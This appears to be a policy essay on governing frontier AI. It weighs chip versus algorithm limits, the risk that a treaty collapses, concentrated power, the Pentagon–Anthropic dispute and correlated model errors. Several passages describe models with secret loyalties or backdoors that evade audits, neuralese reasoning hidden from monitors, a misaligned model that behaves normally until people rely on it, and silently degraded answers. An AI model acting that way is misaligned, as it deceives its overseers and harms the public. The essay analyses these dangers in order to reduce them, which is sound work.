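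Even so, the world had fewer deployed weapons when New START ended than when it began. Both countries keep spare warheads that they could load onto existing missiles, but the treaty did not let their arsenals grow while it lasted. Plan A would let the stock of chips grow 10,000-fold, so its collapse could do much more damage than the end of New START.

A treaty can be worthwhile even if it eventually fails. Deep Cuts' *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* points out that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty guided American missile defence policy for more than two decades before the United States withdrew in 2002.

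### Limiting chips or limiting algorithms

Davidson's alternative is to ban new chips and chip factories and let developers improve their models slowly through better algorithms. The two approaches would leave different things behind:

| | Limit algorithms, add chips (Plan A) | Limit chips, improve algorithms slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Chips after a collapse | Up to 10,000 times the stock of 2030 | Little more than at the start |
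| Algorithms after a collapse | Many published methods that nobody has used | Better methods, already in use |
| Models during the deal | Larger, with reasoning that people can read | Smaller, with reasoning that may be hidden |
| Help for covert projects | Less, if governments guard the chips | More, because algorithms leak |
| Changing course later | Owners would have to destroy chips and factories | Governments could allow more chips |

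The main advantage of adding chips is that developers could rely on large models that reason in ordinary language. Better algorithms may lead to "neuralese", in which a model reasons in internal numbers that people can't read. Davidson accepts that this is a serious drawback of his approach, but thinks developers will have to learn to align such models eventually. He would favour algorithms that work only with very many chips or on specialised hardware, to limit leaks.

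He isn't sure which approach is safer overall. He would start by limiting chips because that choice is easier to reverse. If researchers found they couldn't trust models that used neuralese, governments could allow more chips, although building them would take time. But if Plan A's members found they couldn't detect breaches quickly, they would have to persuade owners to destroy enormously valuable data centres.

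Some readers of Forethought disagreed. One argued that progress in algorithms is less predictable, since somebody might discover a method that learns from far less data. The reader also thought algorithmic progress would be harder to govern, because American and Chinese officials would have to agree on which research was safe, whereas they can count chips. Davidson's approach would also still make an intelligence explosion somewhat faster, because more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers.

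Others want to go further and destroy existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories. A country that broke such a deal would need years to rebuild the industry, so it would have a long breakout time. One of Plan A's authors thinks this might be at least as good as his own plan, but he worries that 100,000 hidden chips, which would hardly matter under Plan A, could be decisive if most other chips had been destroyed.

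Limiting chips seems better if the main fear is collapse, and adding them if it is covert projects or models that nobody can monitor. The authors consider collapse the larger risk, which counts against their own choice to add chips unless the threat to destroy them is credible.

If the regime collapsed, Plan A would leave dozens of companies able to race, while a centralised project would leave only one laboratory. Its staff could still set up rival companies, but they would first have to raise money and get chips.

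### Ending an agreement safely

An agreement can also end because it has succeeded. Finke examined treaties on weapons and the environment and found that they mostly specify how a dissatisfied member may leave. None set conditions for ending the whole treaty. For AI, he proposes that members raise the limit on training compute in steps as they meet agreed conditions.

The conditions for lifting the limits that are easiest to check tend to be poor guides to the danger. A fixed end date is clear, but developers who expect the limits to lapse can prepare for that day, which creates an overhang. If members instead wait for a period without AI accidents, somebody who wants to keep the limits could cause one, and a lack of accidents under the limits is weak evidence of what would happen without them. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness is the best guide to the danger, though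 experts may disagree about how much is enough. Finke therefore wants his proposed organisation to write conditions that cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption.

He would also let a country withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He has in mind a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to match the members and starts building a data centre to house them. The fastest frontier data centre build so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider could catch up, he wouldn't include a right to withdraw.

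That reasoning works only if chips are scarce. Under Plan A, a country that withdrew would already have its data centres, and by Davidson's figures it could complete an intelligence explosion two weeks after its notice ran out. Its rivals would know this and spend the four-month notice period preparing to race. A limit on chips would make the notice period more useful, because a country that left would still have to build up its stock of chips.

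### When a failed regime is worse than none

Davidson points out that the harm from stockpiling chips under a deal that later collapses depends on how dangerous AI would be without the deal. If an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it 100 times faster can't make things much worse. But suppose that without the deal, a shortage of chips would have prevented an intelligence explosion, and the risk of extinction would have been only 10%. The chips stockpiled under the failed deal could then cause an explosion.

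Suppose a deal has a 50% chance of collapsing, and that it removes nine tenths of the risk if it holds. It is then better than no deal, on average, unless a collapse raises the risk to more than 1.9 times what it would have been anyway:

| Risk of catastrophe without a deal | Risk after a collapse that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 30% | 57% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 60% | None, since even certain catastrophe would not cancel it |

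Somebody who puts the risk at 10% therefore has good reason to worry about the overhang, because a much faster race could easily double that risk. For somebody who puts it above about 53%, the deal is worth trying however badly a collapse would end. One of Plan A's authors puts the chance of a great future at only 20% without any slowdown, and at 95% if the plan works well for ten years. By his estimates, the plan is better than no slowdown even if it has a 50% chance of breaking down and no breakdown could lead to a great future.

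A failed regime may also have achieved little while it lasted. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that alignment researchers need capable models to study, and Amodei made a similar argument about a pause in 2023. Before GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had mostly theory and toy experiments. This argument is a stronger objection to a complete halt than to Plan A, under which developers would build AI as capable as top human experts within about five years and use it for safety research. But Plan A would also bring developers closer to a critical attempt. If the deal then collapsed, they would have better safety methods but much less time to use them.

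## Concentration of power

Even a regime that lasted could do great harm, because the people who ran its only frontier project might become too powerful for anyone to restrain. This danger was the main reason Hadshar and Davidson leaned against a single Western project. Mergers that leave two or three developers carry the same danger to a lesser degree.

### How fewer developers concentrate power

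A merger gives one organisation the chips, researchers and models that were divided among several, and leaves nobody else with comparable systems. If the merged developer used its models to hack a bank or sway an election, its opponents would no longer have equally good tools.

If frontier AI development were consolidated, fewer outsiders could expose wrongdoing. Showing that a developer has biased its models in its own favour requires technical expertise, good models for comparison and a reason to speak up, all of which competitors have. Forethought adds that competition gives developers a reason to guarantee that their models serve society rather than the developers themselves.

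A single project would also have less need to sell access. Competing companies have to offer their best models soon and at a reasonable price, or they lose customers. A project without competitors could keep its best model for itself and a few officials, and everyone else would have weaker tools when dealing with the project.

Finally, a single project would probably have closer ties to its government. A president can give far more attention to one project than to five. The project would gain access to the government's money, intelligence and legal powers, and the two would become less independent of each other.

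A merger concentrates power less when few companies already hold most of it. Three companies led the frontier in 2026, so merging them would be a smaller change than merging thirty, but it would still leave the merged company without a close rival.

Concentrated power can do harm even if no one abuses it. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could become cruel at any time. By that standard, people who depended on the goodwill of one AI project would have lost some freedom even if it treated them well.

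### AI-enabled coups

Seizing control of a country usually requires help from many people, who can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies, so that a very small group or one person might be able to seize power.

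A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. Alternatively, a few senior people at a developer or in government could keep exclusive access to AI that far surpasses humans at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They could use it to build power until they were ready for a coup.

Developers could also build secret loyalties into their models. A model with a secret loyalty behaves normally but covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group. For example, the head of an AI company might train a model for military robots that passes every security test and later turns the robots against the government. If the model also helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

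A secret loyalty is harder to find than an ordinary backdoor, in which a fixed trigger sets off the hidden behaviour. *AI Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a backdoored drone that works normally until it sees a certain visual marker on the battlefield. A model with a broad secret loyalty doesn't need a fixed trigger, because it can judge when to act. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes test models with narrow secret loyalties, which auditors can miss if they only question the models from outside.

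Adding developers increases both the number of people who could catch a plot and the number who could start one. Suppose each developer's leaders have a 1% chance of planting a secret loyalty in its AI, and outsiders would expose a single project's plot only 10% of the time. With one project, the risk of an undetected plot is 0.9%. With five developers, the chance that at least one tries is 4.9%, so their rivals would have to expose about 82% of plots to bring the risk down to 0.9%.

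The comparison probably overstates the risk from five companies, since a plotter at one company would control only some of the country's AI systems and the others could resist. *AI-enabled coups* therefore recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. It also recommends that developers enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several parties.

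### A frontier that requires permission

Power can also concentrate without a coup. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski objects that a handful of companies increasingly decide who may work at the frontier and what research those people may do. Universities produced many of the ideas behind frontier models but have almost no access to state-of-the-art systems.

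Konwinski's main example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when users appeared to be training a competing AI. Researchers protested and Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski thought the deeper problem was that the company had assumed the decision was its to make. The example also shows how measures against distillation can concentrate power.

Konwinski compares AI to the early internet, which incumbent telecom and computing companies could have turned into a closed system. Engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee instead designed it so that anyone could build on it without permission. Konwinski wants a research commons with frontier-scale computing, public and philanthropic money, and access to the best models, so that top researchers don't have to join a private laboratory.

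Konwinski argues that openness also makes AI safer, because medicine and aviation improved when people could openly find and correct mistakes. This is a good argument for letting more researchers study existing models, but a much weaker one for critical attempts, because nobody can correct their failures afterwards. If the commons trained its own frontier models, it would become another developer able to make such an attempt, although Konwinski doesn't expect it to match the largest companies' budgets. A commons that only studied other developers' models would avoid this problem, but those developers would still decide what it could see.

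### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 gave some evidence of how far a developer and a government can restrain each other. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) contains the undisputed facts. The American military had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

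On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's leaders that his department had many other vendors and that none of them would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The court noted that these threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

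After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. In August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but accepted that the department was free to choose another vendor.

In September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government in a parallel case under a different law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the law covers the risk this creates even if the company means well. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that any replacement vendor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same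 designation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

The government has a reasonable concern too. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. A company that could decide which wars its government may fight would also concentrate power, and voters couldn't remove its executives. Officials also worried about hidden biases or backdoors in Claude, a concern much like that about secret loyalties. But the California court found that Anthropic had no access to models already in military use, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings people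 can't inspect.

Anthropic's restrictions were therefore a weak check. They existed only in a contract, and the company could neither see what the military did with Claude nor block it. Other companies were willing to take its place. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, write that these companies' deals appear to give the Pentagon more control, though media reports suggest the Pentagon has struggled to remove Claude from critical systems. Anthropic's refusal seems to have caused the Pentagon delay and trouble without preventing either banned use.

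Competition makes this kind of refusal less effective, because a government can go to whichever developer has the fewest objections. Suppose each developer has an independent 50% chance of refusing a dangerous request. A single developer would stop the request half the time, but five would all refuse only about 3% of the time. Supporters of consolidation could therefore argue that a single developer would be a better check on the state.

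That conclusion holds only if the single developer could refuse. A government with no other vendor would have a much stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act or take over the project, and officials might already be running it. Anthropic could resist partly because it had other customers and went to court as a separate company. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, also supported it in a brief listed in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In a national project, these employees would have the same employer as the officials they were criticising.

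Competition also protects the government from developers. The Pentagon could walk away from Anthropic because it had alternatives. If there were only one private developer, the Pentagon would have to accept that company's terms or force the company to change them.

### Would the AI obey anyone?

People who expect misalignment can reply that these dangers arise only if AI systems obey the people trying to seize power and hand it over to them afterwards. If developers have a 90% chance of failing to align their systems, people could use them to take over in at most the other 10% of cases. Someone with that view would reasonably accept a good deal of concentrated power in exchange for fewer critical attempts.

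In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter gave two reasons to worry about coups. First, if an AI system took over a country and then gave power to the person who had asked for it, alignment would seem to be working, so there would probably have been no takeover without that person's coup. Second, the commenter thought even an attempted coup would make it very easy for a misaligned system to seize power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust the AI with the means to take over and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time.

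The point about attempted coups should matter most to someone who thinks misalignment is likely, because it means concentrated power can cause a loss of control. Some abuses also require much less obedience from models than a coup does. A government could use imperfectly obedient models for mass surveillance, and a monopolist could use them to overcharge customers.

### Safeguards for a single project

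The most developed safeguard is Hadshar and Davidson's proposal to confine the central project to pretraining and safety testing. The project could also do the further training it needed for those tasks, including making AI agents for its own research. More than five separate companies would adapt and sell its models. The project could not charge customers monopoly prices or spend the profits on political influence, and no Western rival could push it to cut corners on pretraining.

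As reinforcement learning becomes more important, this design becomes less effective at limiting critical attempts but better at spreading power, because the companies would do more of the work that makes a model useful. The project would still have its own research agents, possibly the most capable in the world, which its leaders could use for other purposes. It could also favour one company over the rest unless somebody made it offer all of them the same terms.

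Forethought suggests another way to limit a leading developer's advantage, by making it sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year (fivefold from training compute and threefold from better algorithms), those models would be about ten months behind. But each buyer could then develop a near-frontier model further, which consolidation is supposed to prevent.

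Dividing the votes would keep one person from controlling the project. Individuals probably vary more than boards in their attitude to risk, and one reckless decision about a critical attempt can outweigh many careful ones. But if an average board would lead everyone to disaster, an unusually careful individual might be safer. The votes also have to be divided so that no member can decide alone, whereas MacAskill's draft treaty would let the United States make ordinary decisions by itself. Voting restrains only decisions that are put to a vote, so it would not stop someone from planting a secret loyalty in an AI.

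Transparency could help with secret plots. The project could publish what its models can do and how it assesses their risks without revealing the algorithms that covert projects want. Ruling out secret loyalties would also require independent auditors to examine the training data and the models' internal workings, but after a merger, few qualified people might be left who had never worked for the project.

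Legislators could also forbid the project from lobbying, buying political advertising or investing in media companies. This would limit its influence on the public, but a project that worked closely with the president wouldn't need lobbyists to be heard. The ban also wouldn't stop officials from seeking the project's help to stay in power.

### What would keep the rules in force?

A company with competitors sells access to its models because it would otherwise lose business, whereas a single project would do so only while an enforceable rule required it. As Forethought puts it, the safeguards would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". In 2024, Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that seemed nearly strong enough to stop a very powerful project from ignoring such safeguards.

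Courts would probably be too slow on their own. The California court gave its judgment six months after Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic. By Davidson's estimates for Plan A, an intelligence explosion could take two weeks if developers had stockpiled enough chips. Courts also depend on officials to carry out their orders, and those officials might be the people they ruled against.

Physical controls, such as the divided keys and kill switches in MacAskill's design, don't depend on the project's cooperation in the same way. But the project's leaders could copy the decrypted weights before anyone used these controls, and outsiders would have less control over the project if it learned to make its own chips.

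Developers could also train the AI systems to refuse to help anyone, including the project's leaders, break the rules. This could work against a small group of plotters, who would need the AI's help to replace the people who might resist. But it would work only if alignment succeeds and someone keeps the leaders from secretly retraining the systems. The project would need all these controls before it became powerful, because afterwards it could refuse them.

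A second project of similar strength may be the most dependable enforcer, because it would have the expertise to notice violations and a strong reason to report them. But it would also be a second organisation able to make critical attempts.

### Comparing the two risks

Whether consolidation is worth the danger depends on how large each risk is and how much a merger changes it. Let m be the chance of catastrophe from misalignment, and c the chance that a small group uses AI to seize permanent power if there is no such catastrophe. The total risk is then:

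m + (1 − m)c

Suppose that merging all the developers would cut m by a fifth and raise c from 2% to 7%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the answer changes with m:

| Misalignment risk with several developers | Total risk with several developers | Total risk with one project |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9% | 10.7% |
| 10% | 11.8% | 14.4% |
| 20% | 21.6% | 21.9% |
| 30% | 31.4% | 29.3% |
| 50% | 51.0% | 44.2% |

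The merger reduces the total risk only if m is above about 21%. Hadshar and Davidson estimate that m is below 10%, so on these assumptions they are right to oppose a merger, while Yudkowsky would be right to accept one, even if all three agreed completely about the danger of a coup.

The break-even point is sensitive to the other assumptions. If the merger halved the misalignment risk, it would be worthwhile if that risk started above about 10%. If it raised the chance of a takeover to 20%, the misalignment risk would have to be above 53%. The commenter's argument about attempted coups also raises the break-even point, because a merger that encouraged coups would reduce misalignment risk by less. If it cut that risk by only a tenth, the break-even point would be 35%.

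The calculation assumes a permanent dictatorship would be as bad as a misalignment catastrophe. Someone who considered it half as bad would favour the merger above about 11%. The comparison between the two outcomes is partly a moral judgment, so better forecasts wouldn't settle it.

The form of consolidation also matters. Suppose a common limit on separate companies also cut misalignment risk by a fifth, but raised the chance of a takeover only from 2% to 3%. The limit would be worthwhile if the misalignment risk was above about 5%. The increase in takeover risk might well be larger, because an authority that can halt every developer is also very powerful. But it would not need to own the models or the chips, so it would have fewer means of seizing a country than a single project would.

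## Fewer approaches and shared failures

Separate developers under a common limit could each try a different way of making AI safe, whereas a single project might try only one. Suppose there are five approaches to alignment, each with an independent 20% chance of producing a safe method. A project that pursued one would have a 20% chance of success. If five developers each pursued a different one, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

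The extra chances help only if people can tell which approach works before they rely on it. If all five look equally good in tests and everyone adopts one at random, the chance that it is safe is still 20%. If each developer makes a critical attempt with its own approach, the chance that all five are safe is 0.03%. Diversity is therefore most useful while developers are experimenting on systems too weak to do lasting harm. Davidson's hope that one careful developer could rescue the others also depends on the others recognising that its solution works.

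Picking the right answer from several models' answers can be difficult even on ordinary questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one language model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so their errors didn't cancel out.

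### What parallel research buys

The economist Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, modelled when the US Air Force should pay for several competing designs at once. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, goes through an example that Nelson published in 1961. An air force wants a new fighter. Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the design turns out to be good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it takes another $100 million and 50 months. The expected results are:

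| Strategy | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80 million | 66 months |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one. The second costs $10 million, but it raises the chance of having a good design from 40% to 64%, which saves $12 million on average in later development. If each month of delay costs the air force $1 million, building three at once is the best of the parallel strategies.

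Nelson thought parallel projects were most clearly worthwhile when the advance was large, nobody knew which design was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the finished system. Alignment research meets the first two conditions. It meets the third when the prototypes are experiments on weak models, but not when the prototype is a critical attempt, because failure could mean losing everything.

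The last row of the table comes from Scherer, who pointed out that Nelson had ignored the option of trying designs in sequence. An air force that stops as soon as it finds a good design spends less but waits longer. Working in sequence also helps when lessons from one project can improve the next. People who want AI to develop slowly would hardly mind the extra months, so they could reasonably prefer one patient project that tries several approaches in turn. The people running it would have to be willing to abandon an approach after spending years on it.

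### Could one project run parallel teams?

The Manhattan Project shows the risk of backing fewer approaches. According to Scherer, American officials initially backed five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb. In May 1942 they expected each to cost about $100 million, and they carried four into production. The ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the favourites were gaseous diffusion and centrifuges, both of which separate the useful form of uranium from the rest. The centrifuges proved unworkable at the time, and officials cancelled the centrifuge plant in November 1942. If they had backed only one of the two favourites, they could easily have picked the one that failed.

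Government support for the tokamak may have kept better fusion designs from being discovered. If progress depended on better magnets instead, little was lost. Fusion and the atomic bomb both relied heavily on government money, but only the bomb's funders clearly hedged by backing several approaches.

One explanation is that some governments wanted a quick result more than others. Scherer's calculations show that the more valuable success is, the more approaches a funder should pay for at once. A wartime government that feared a German bomb had strong reason to pay for four. A central AI project would have the same reason if it were racing China. It would have less reason if it had been set up to slow AI development, though it could then try approaches one after another.

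*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues more generally that a single decision-maker need not lose diversity. Its example is employers that use algorithms to choose among job applicants. A single shared system can always match several separate ones by simulating them all, and it may do better by pooling their information. In simulations, a shared system that combined many algorithms did best, separate algorithms did almost as well, and a shared system with only one algorithm did worst.

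Teams inside one project would still have more in common than separate companies. They would probably start from the same base model, use the same tests and answer to the same leaders. Suppose each team has a 20% chance of success overall, but there is a 30% chance that something they share, such as a mistaken belief about what alignment requires, makes all five teams fail. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 57%, compared with 67% for five independent developers. That is a real loss, but 57% is still nearly three times the chance with a single approach.

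A merger therefore needn't destroy much diversity if the project's leaders want to keep it. Getting them to keep funding teams they think are wrong is harder. Once one approach looks best, moving everyone to it seems efficient. A dissenting team has nowhere else to get chips, whereas a separate company only has to persuade its own investors.

### Why separate companies may converge

Having several AI companies does not guarantee different approaches to alignment. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined seven alignment techniques and seven conditions under which they might fail. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these failure modes, though with notable variation. The conditions include developers being unwilling to accept weaker performance or other drawbacks for the sake of safety, and capabilities advancing very far or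 in sudden jumps.

The overlap matters because developers increasingly plan to combine imperfect safeguards in the hope that at least one will hold. Dung and Mai give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing. A less reliable technique can therefore add more protection than a more reliable one if it fails under different conditions from the rest.

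Some of the seven techniques, such as learning from human or AI feedback and adjusting a model's internal representations, fit easily into the way companies already train models. Others would require larger changes. Scientist AI, for instance, is a proposal by Bengio and colleagues for a system that explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals of its own. Competing companies have little commercial reason to try something so different, since it may set them back. A central project or a public funder could pay for it, and in this respect consolidation might increase the variety of approaches.

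Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed why competitors may end up in an algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, even when this hurts them all. In their model, two firms each hire one person, choosing in random order. Each can rank the applicants by its own judgment or use a more accurate algorithm that is also available to its rival.

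Suppose, for example, that two firms are hiring from a large pool with only one good applicant. Each firm's own judgment ranks that person first 60% of the time, while a shared algorithm ranks them first 70% of the time and second another 10%. If both firms use their own judgment, the first to choose has a 60% chance of hiring the good applicant, and if it misses, the second also has a 60% chance, so one of them succeeds 84% of the time. If both use the algorithm, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, and one of them succeeds only 80% of the time. But each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it.

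Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, there is some better algorithm that two firms would both adopt even though doing so leaves them jointly worse off, however accurate their own judgment is. AI developers face a similar temptation when one training method works best. Each has good reason to copy it, but if they all do, nobody is left working on a method that might have succeeded where it fails.

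The harm from monoculture may be small in ordinary markets. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds a limit on how much a hiring market can lose from it, and concludes that it doesn't seem to seriously threaten overall welfare in the markets modeled. This is reassuring about the average quality of decisions, but for critical attempts, the chance that everyone fails at once matters more.

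### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. The computers crashed, and often could not restart. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included many at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand because they crashed before they could download the correction.

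Thousands of organisations had separately bought CrowdStrike's product, and their systems still failed within the same hour or so. Organisations that make decisions independently can therefore still fail together. People recovered from this outage because most of the world's computers kept working, including Mac and Linux machines running CrowdStrike's software, and because a crashed computer doesn't resist repair.

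AI could fail in a similar way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so a single fault can spread to all of them. Consolidation would make this worse if it left the whole economy using one developer's model. A company can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to a few machines first, but this works less well against a misaligned model that behaves normally until many people depend on it.

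### Four developers with a shared flaw

Whether it is better for developers to fail together or separately depends on the consequences of a single failure. Suppose four developers each make a critical attempt, and each has a 9.75% chance of failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one developer fails is 34%, and the chance that all four fail is 0.009%.

Now suppose that each of four developers has a 5% chance of failing because of a flaw in a method they all use, and a separate 5% chance of failing because of its own mistake. Each still fails 9.75% of the time, since 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975. But the chance that at least one fails drops to 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%, while the chance that all four fail rises to 5%, more than 500 times what it was.

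The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but the shared cause makes them cluster. Clustering helps if any one failure is fatal, because humanity survives more often. It hurts if sound systems could contain a failed one, because the chance that no sound system is left is much higher.

Most people are unsure which of these is true. Let w be the chance that a failure by some developers, but not all, is catastrophic anyway. The total risk is:

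(chance that all fail) + w × (chance that some fail but not all)

The shared cause makes catastrophe less likely if w is above about 31% and more likely if it is lower. A single project making one attempt with the same 9.75% risk would be safer than four independent developers if w is above 29%, and safer than four developers with the shared cause if w is above 27%.

The shared cause thus barely changes the conditions under which a merger is worthwhile, but it roughly halves both the benefit and the harm, because developers already tend to fail together. With independent failures, merging four developers into one lowers the chance that at least one developer fails by 24 percentage points and raises the chance that every developer fails by nearly 10. With the shared cause, the changes are 13 and 5 points.

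### How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured how often language models give the same wrong answers, though nobody has measured how often critical attempts fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

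Models from the same company agreed somewhat more, but more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models. It sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its band. Adjusted for chance, the similarity of their mistakes rose with capability. Harder questions explained little of the increase.

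The trend seems to have continued in newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always fail together. They made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

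Hossain and colleagues also calculated that such a panel of n judges, with an average correlation of ρ, provides as much evidence as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 therefore count as 3/2.12, or about 1.4, independent ones. Frontier models from different companies were roughly as correlated as different versions of Google's Gemini, so mixing companies added little independence.

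Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail together. If three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and no two models' errors are correlated, all three might never be wrong together, or they might be wrong together on a quarter of the questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, whereas a calculation from the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. They all failed on only 17 problems, but the result suggests that some causes of error affect every model at once, like the shared flaw in the example of the four developers.

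Forecasts appear to be even more alike. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters. The method probably explains part of this correlation, because it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who knew nothing and always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors.

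### Evidence that models differ

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks and found that the best ones failed less alike than the weaker ones, the opposite of what Kim and Goel found. The errors of Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, had a correlation of only 0.12, while those of the weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. The study doesn't overturn the larger ones, because it is much smaller and measures how far answers deviate from a standard, but it shows that the result depends on the task.

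Some apparent shared errors may come from flawed test questions. In a small test of GPT-4.1 and several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found six questions that every model got wrong, often confidently. It lists flawed questions as one possible explanation, alongside shared misconceptions and similar training data. If the answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly will all be marked wrong.

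Developers may also be able to make their models less alike. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how differently 38 models generate text by measuring how much one model's answers helped a compression program shorten another's. On ten unrelated benchmarks, the pairs that generated text most differently shared more errors than chance would explain, but they had about half as many of these excess errors as the most similar pairs. The study doesn't show that making models more different would reduce their shared errors.

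Buying from more companies may not be enough to prevent shared failures. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), misleading information caused AI traders to make the same mistakes at the same time, and prices strayed five to seven times as far from their true values as they did without AI traders. Adding models from more providers did not remove the main cause, which was that the models started from similar assumptions.

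### How correlated today's developers are

In the example of the four developers, the shared cause gives any two of them a correlation of 0.49. That is close to what Hossain and colleagues measured, so the example may be a reasonable guide if critical attempts are as correlated as answers on tests. The same calculation works for other correlations, with each developer's chance of failure still at 9.75%:

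| Correlation between any two developers | Somebody fails | All four fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 0.009% |
| 0.12 (Claude and Gemini in *Response drift*) | 31% | 1.3% |
| 0.49 (the example) | 23% | 5% |
| 0.56 (three frontier judges in Hossain and colleagues) | 21% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 9.75% | 9.75% |

Even a correlation of 0.12 makes a joint failure about 140 times as likely as it would be if failures were independent. Multiplying the developers' failure rates together therefore overstates how well they protect one another. But even at a correlation of 0.56, the chance that at least one developer fails remains well above the chance that a single attempt fails, so separate attempts still add risk.

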